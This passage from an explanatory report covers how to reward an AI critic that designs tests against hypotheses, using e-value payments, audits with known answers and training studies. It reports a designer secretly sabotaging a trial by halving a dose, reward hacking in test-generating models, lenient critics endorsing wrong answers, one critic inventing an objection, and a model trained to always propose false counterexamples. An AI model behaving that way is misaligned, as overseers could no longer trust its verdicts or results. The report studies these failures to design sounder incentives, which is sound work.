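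In the laboratory, a true hypothesis corresponds to the useless drug and a refutation to approval, so a false refutation corresponds to the regulator's false positive. Bates and colleagues call a payment rule incentive-aligned if an agent who knows that the null hypothesis is true can't expect to profit from the trial. They prove that these rules are exactly the e-values multiplied by the cost of the trial. For a single test at the 5% level, the reward can be at most 20 times the cost.

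The same condition sets the lower limit on L. A designer who gains 1 or loses L has in effect staked L for a possible return of 1 + L. With a 5% chance of winning, the average return is less than the stake only if L is above 0.053. At L = 0.053, the possible return is 20 times the stake.

Bates and colleagues also compare versions of the US drug approval process, assuming that trials cost $50 million in total and approval is worth $10 billion. If the regulator requires success in two independent trials, a useless drug passes 0.06% of the time and its maker loses $44 million on average. If the regulator requires success in only one of the two, the drug passes 4.9% of the time and its maker gains $444 million on average. They add that a bluffing company would prefer cheap, small trials, as a Test designer would under the non-detection rule.

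The laboratory could also reward the Test designer by accumulated e-value, so that a stake of 1 unit on the first test returns the final capital. The three tests that refuted X in the earlier e-value example would have turned 1 unit into 29. Bates and colleagues show how to extend their rules to several rounds in which the agent can stop at any time and keep the current reward. Rewarding by e-value gives partial credit for partial evidence and doesn't need a separate penalty, because the designer can't expect to profit from betting against a true hypothesis.

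Such rewards vary a lot, which can make them hard to learn from. Rewarding the designer with the logarithm of each e-value would reduce the variation. With converted p-values at κ = 0.5, the average reward would be at most −0.19 for testing a true hypothesis, and about 2 for a test with 50 batches per group if X does nothing.

A laboratory can also let the designer choose between contracts. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) describes menus in which each contract has its own threshold, up-front cost and reward, so that the agent's choice reveals private information. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) reports that such menus can match the performance of a decision-maker who already knows the agent's own estimate of its chance of success. For example, one contract could pay 1 for a successful repeat and charge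 0.25 for a failed one, while another pays 2 for a success and charges 2 for a failure. The second is better only for a designer who expects the repeat to succeed more than about 64% of the time. The laboratory could use the designer's choice to decide which refutations to repeat first.

None of these contracts protects against sabotage. Bates and colleagues assume that the agent can't secretly influence the trial's outcome, but a Test designer could do so by halving the dose of X, which would make bets against a true hypothesis profitable. The laboratory can pay by e-value instead of using the penalty, but it still has to check the prediction and have someone else run the test.

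### Hypotheses with known answers

The laboratory can measure the false-refutation rate directly by mixing in hypotheses that it knows to be true, without telling the Test designer which they are. Suppose it includes sixty and raises an alarm if the designer refutes seven or more of them. A designer whose real rate is the permitted 5% sets off the alarm 3% of the time, and one whose real rate is 20% sets it off 97% of the time. With only twenty such hypotheses and an alarm at four refutations, the designer with the 20% rate goes undetected about 41% of the time.

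Weston and colleagues use the same idea in their benchmark. In about 30% of tasks nothing is wrong with the simulator, so an agent that distrusts everything does badly on them. All nine models did well on these tasks, which means their failures elsewhere didn't come from general scepticism or a general inability to measure.

An audit is useful only if the designer can't recognise the known cases. A language model was trained on text about most established chemical effects, so it could refute only unfamiliar claims. Unpublished results from the laboratory's own records would be better test cases. The laboratory could also plant effects of a known size in new data.

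The "known" answers can be wrong too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, reviewed the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and flagged problems in 646 of them. One test required a program to create three files with the same name in one folder, which is impossible, so every correct program failed. A critic rewarded for refutations can win by truthfully reporting that the program fails the test. Elasky and colleagues therefore accepted each corrected test only after running it on a reference solution.

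Several systems that train AI models to write tests for computer programs build this check into the reward. *ATGen* (2025) rewards a test for breaking a faulty program only if the test itself is correct. *Code-A1* (2026) runs each test on a known-correct program and, if the expected answer is wrong, replaces it with the program's output. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first reward tests that a correct program passes, and later only those that a faulty program also fails. They warn that a reward that ignores the first condition invites reward hacking. But if the reward requires both conditions from the start, a small model earns it so rarely that it learns almost nothing.

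A laboratory testing a new hypothesis has no equivalent of the known-correct program, because nobody knows yet whether the hypothesis is true. But it can first train the designer on hypotheses with known answers. Kenton and colleagues found that their critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they rewarded it for classifying them correctly. It learned much more slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct answer.

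### Critics that object too little

Penalties and audits make the Test designer more cautious, and a designer that never refutes anything has a false-refutation rate of zero. A high L makes this worse. At L = 4, a repeat with 80% power never has a positive expected reward, even if the designer is certain that the hypothesis is false. Agents who dislike risk will stop sooner, and Bates and colleagues note that their contracts may drive away some risk-averse companies with effective drugs.

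Language models may already lean toward agreement when they aren't rewarded for refuting. Elasky and colleagues had critics judge answers to programming and logic problems, and let them agree or disagree. Critics endorsed a wrong answer in 7% to 20% of all rounds and objected to a right one in 1% to 11%. Most of the answers were right, so the difference is larger when mistaken endorsements are counted as a share of wrong answers and mistaken objections as a share of right ones.

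| Critic | Problems | Wrong answers it endorsed | Right answers it objected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Logic | 22% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Logic | 51% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Programming | 53% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programming | 27% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 37% | 16% |

Each critic judged answers from its own model, which may have made it more lenient because it could share the mistakes behind them. Using different models for the Proposer and the Test designer might help. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports a stronger case, in which a model criticised its own reasoning. After fine-tuning on examples, the model marked 4% of its answers as wrong, although 27% were.

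Some critics also made up objections to correct answers. One Qwen critic traced a correct program by hand, skipped a line that updated a variable, and claimed that the program gave the wrong output. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. A separate agent that ran the program would have shown that its output was right.

A critic rewarded for how another model's answers change after its criticism can become too conservative or too aggressive. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes both failures. Some critics left wrong answers alone, while others risked turning right answers into wrong ones. The paper's remedy is to train critics to tell right answers from wrong ones before training them to give helpful advice.

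It seems sensible to start a Test designer with a moderate penalty, perhaps L = 0.5, and to include both known-false and known-true hypotheses in the audit. At that penalty and 80% power, the designer loses about 0.43 for a chance refutation and earns 0.70 for a correct one. The laboratory can raise the penalty if the designer refutes too many true hypotheses and lower it if too many false ones survive. It could also pay a small flat fee for every admitted test, whatever the verdict, so that the designer earns something for careful work even when the Proposer is usually right. The error budget limits the number of such tests, so the designer couldn't collect fees indefinitely.

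### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained a Test designer on statistical refutations and measured how many of its refutations were false. The closest experiment is in mathematics, where a program can check a counterexample exactly.

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, made 4,707 false conjectures by removing a necessary condition from true theorems. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to find counterexamples, and then tested it on 347 true theorems, where calling a theorem false is a false refutation.

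Before training, the model labeled only 2.6% of the true theorems false, though it often ran out of space before giving a verdict. After it was trained to imitate sample counterexamples, it labeled 70% of the true theorems false. It had learned the form of a counterexample without learning to tell when one exists. In one case, it offered a textbook counterexample, the functions xⁿ on the interval from 0 to 1, against a theorem whose conditions rule those functions out.

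The team then continued training with rewards from the checking program, using two reward schemes. The first rewarded the model only for showing that the conclusion failed, and scored a failed attempt the same as answering "none". The second also gave partial credit for attempts that met some of the theorem's conditions, and penalised "none".

| Training | Counterexamples found for false conjectures | True theorems recognised, when asked for a counterexample | True theorems recognised, when asked "true or false?" |
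|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 27% | 36% |
| Imitation only | 35% | 0% | 21% |
| Then rewards with partial credit | 49% | 33% | 71% |
| Then rewards without partial credit | 46% | 66% | 75% |

*The last two rows are averages over four training runs; the imitation row is from one run*

Under the two rewards, the model found real counterexamples about equally well but behaved very differently when none existed. With partial credit, a failed attempt could earn up to 0.35, while answering "none" lost 0.20, so the model learned to always propose a counterexample. The difference was consistent across all four runs when the model was asked for a counterexample, but not when it was asked only whether the theorem was true.

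This is a reason not to reward a Test designer for results that only come close to a refutation, and not to penalise it for reporting that it found no good test. Rewarding it by e-value also gives partial credit, but weak evidence against a true hypothesis then lowers its reward on average. It is unknown whether that difference is enough to prevent the same habit in training. Both versions of the reward also relied on a program that recognised a false counterexample immediately. But a laboratory can only repeat the experiment, and even a good repeat will wrongly confirm up to one in twenty chance refutations.
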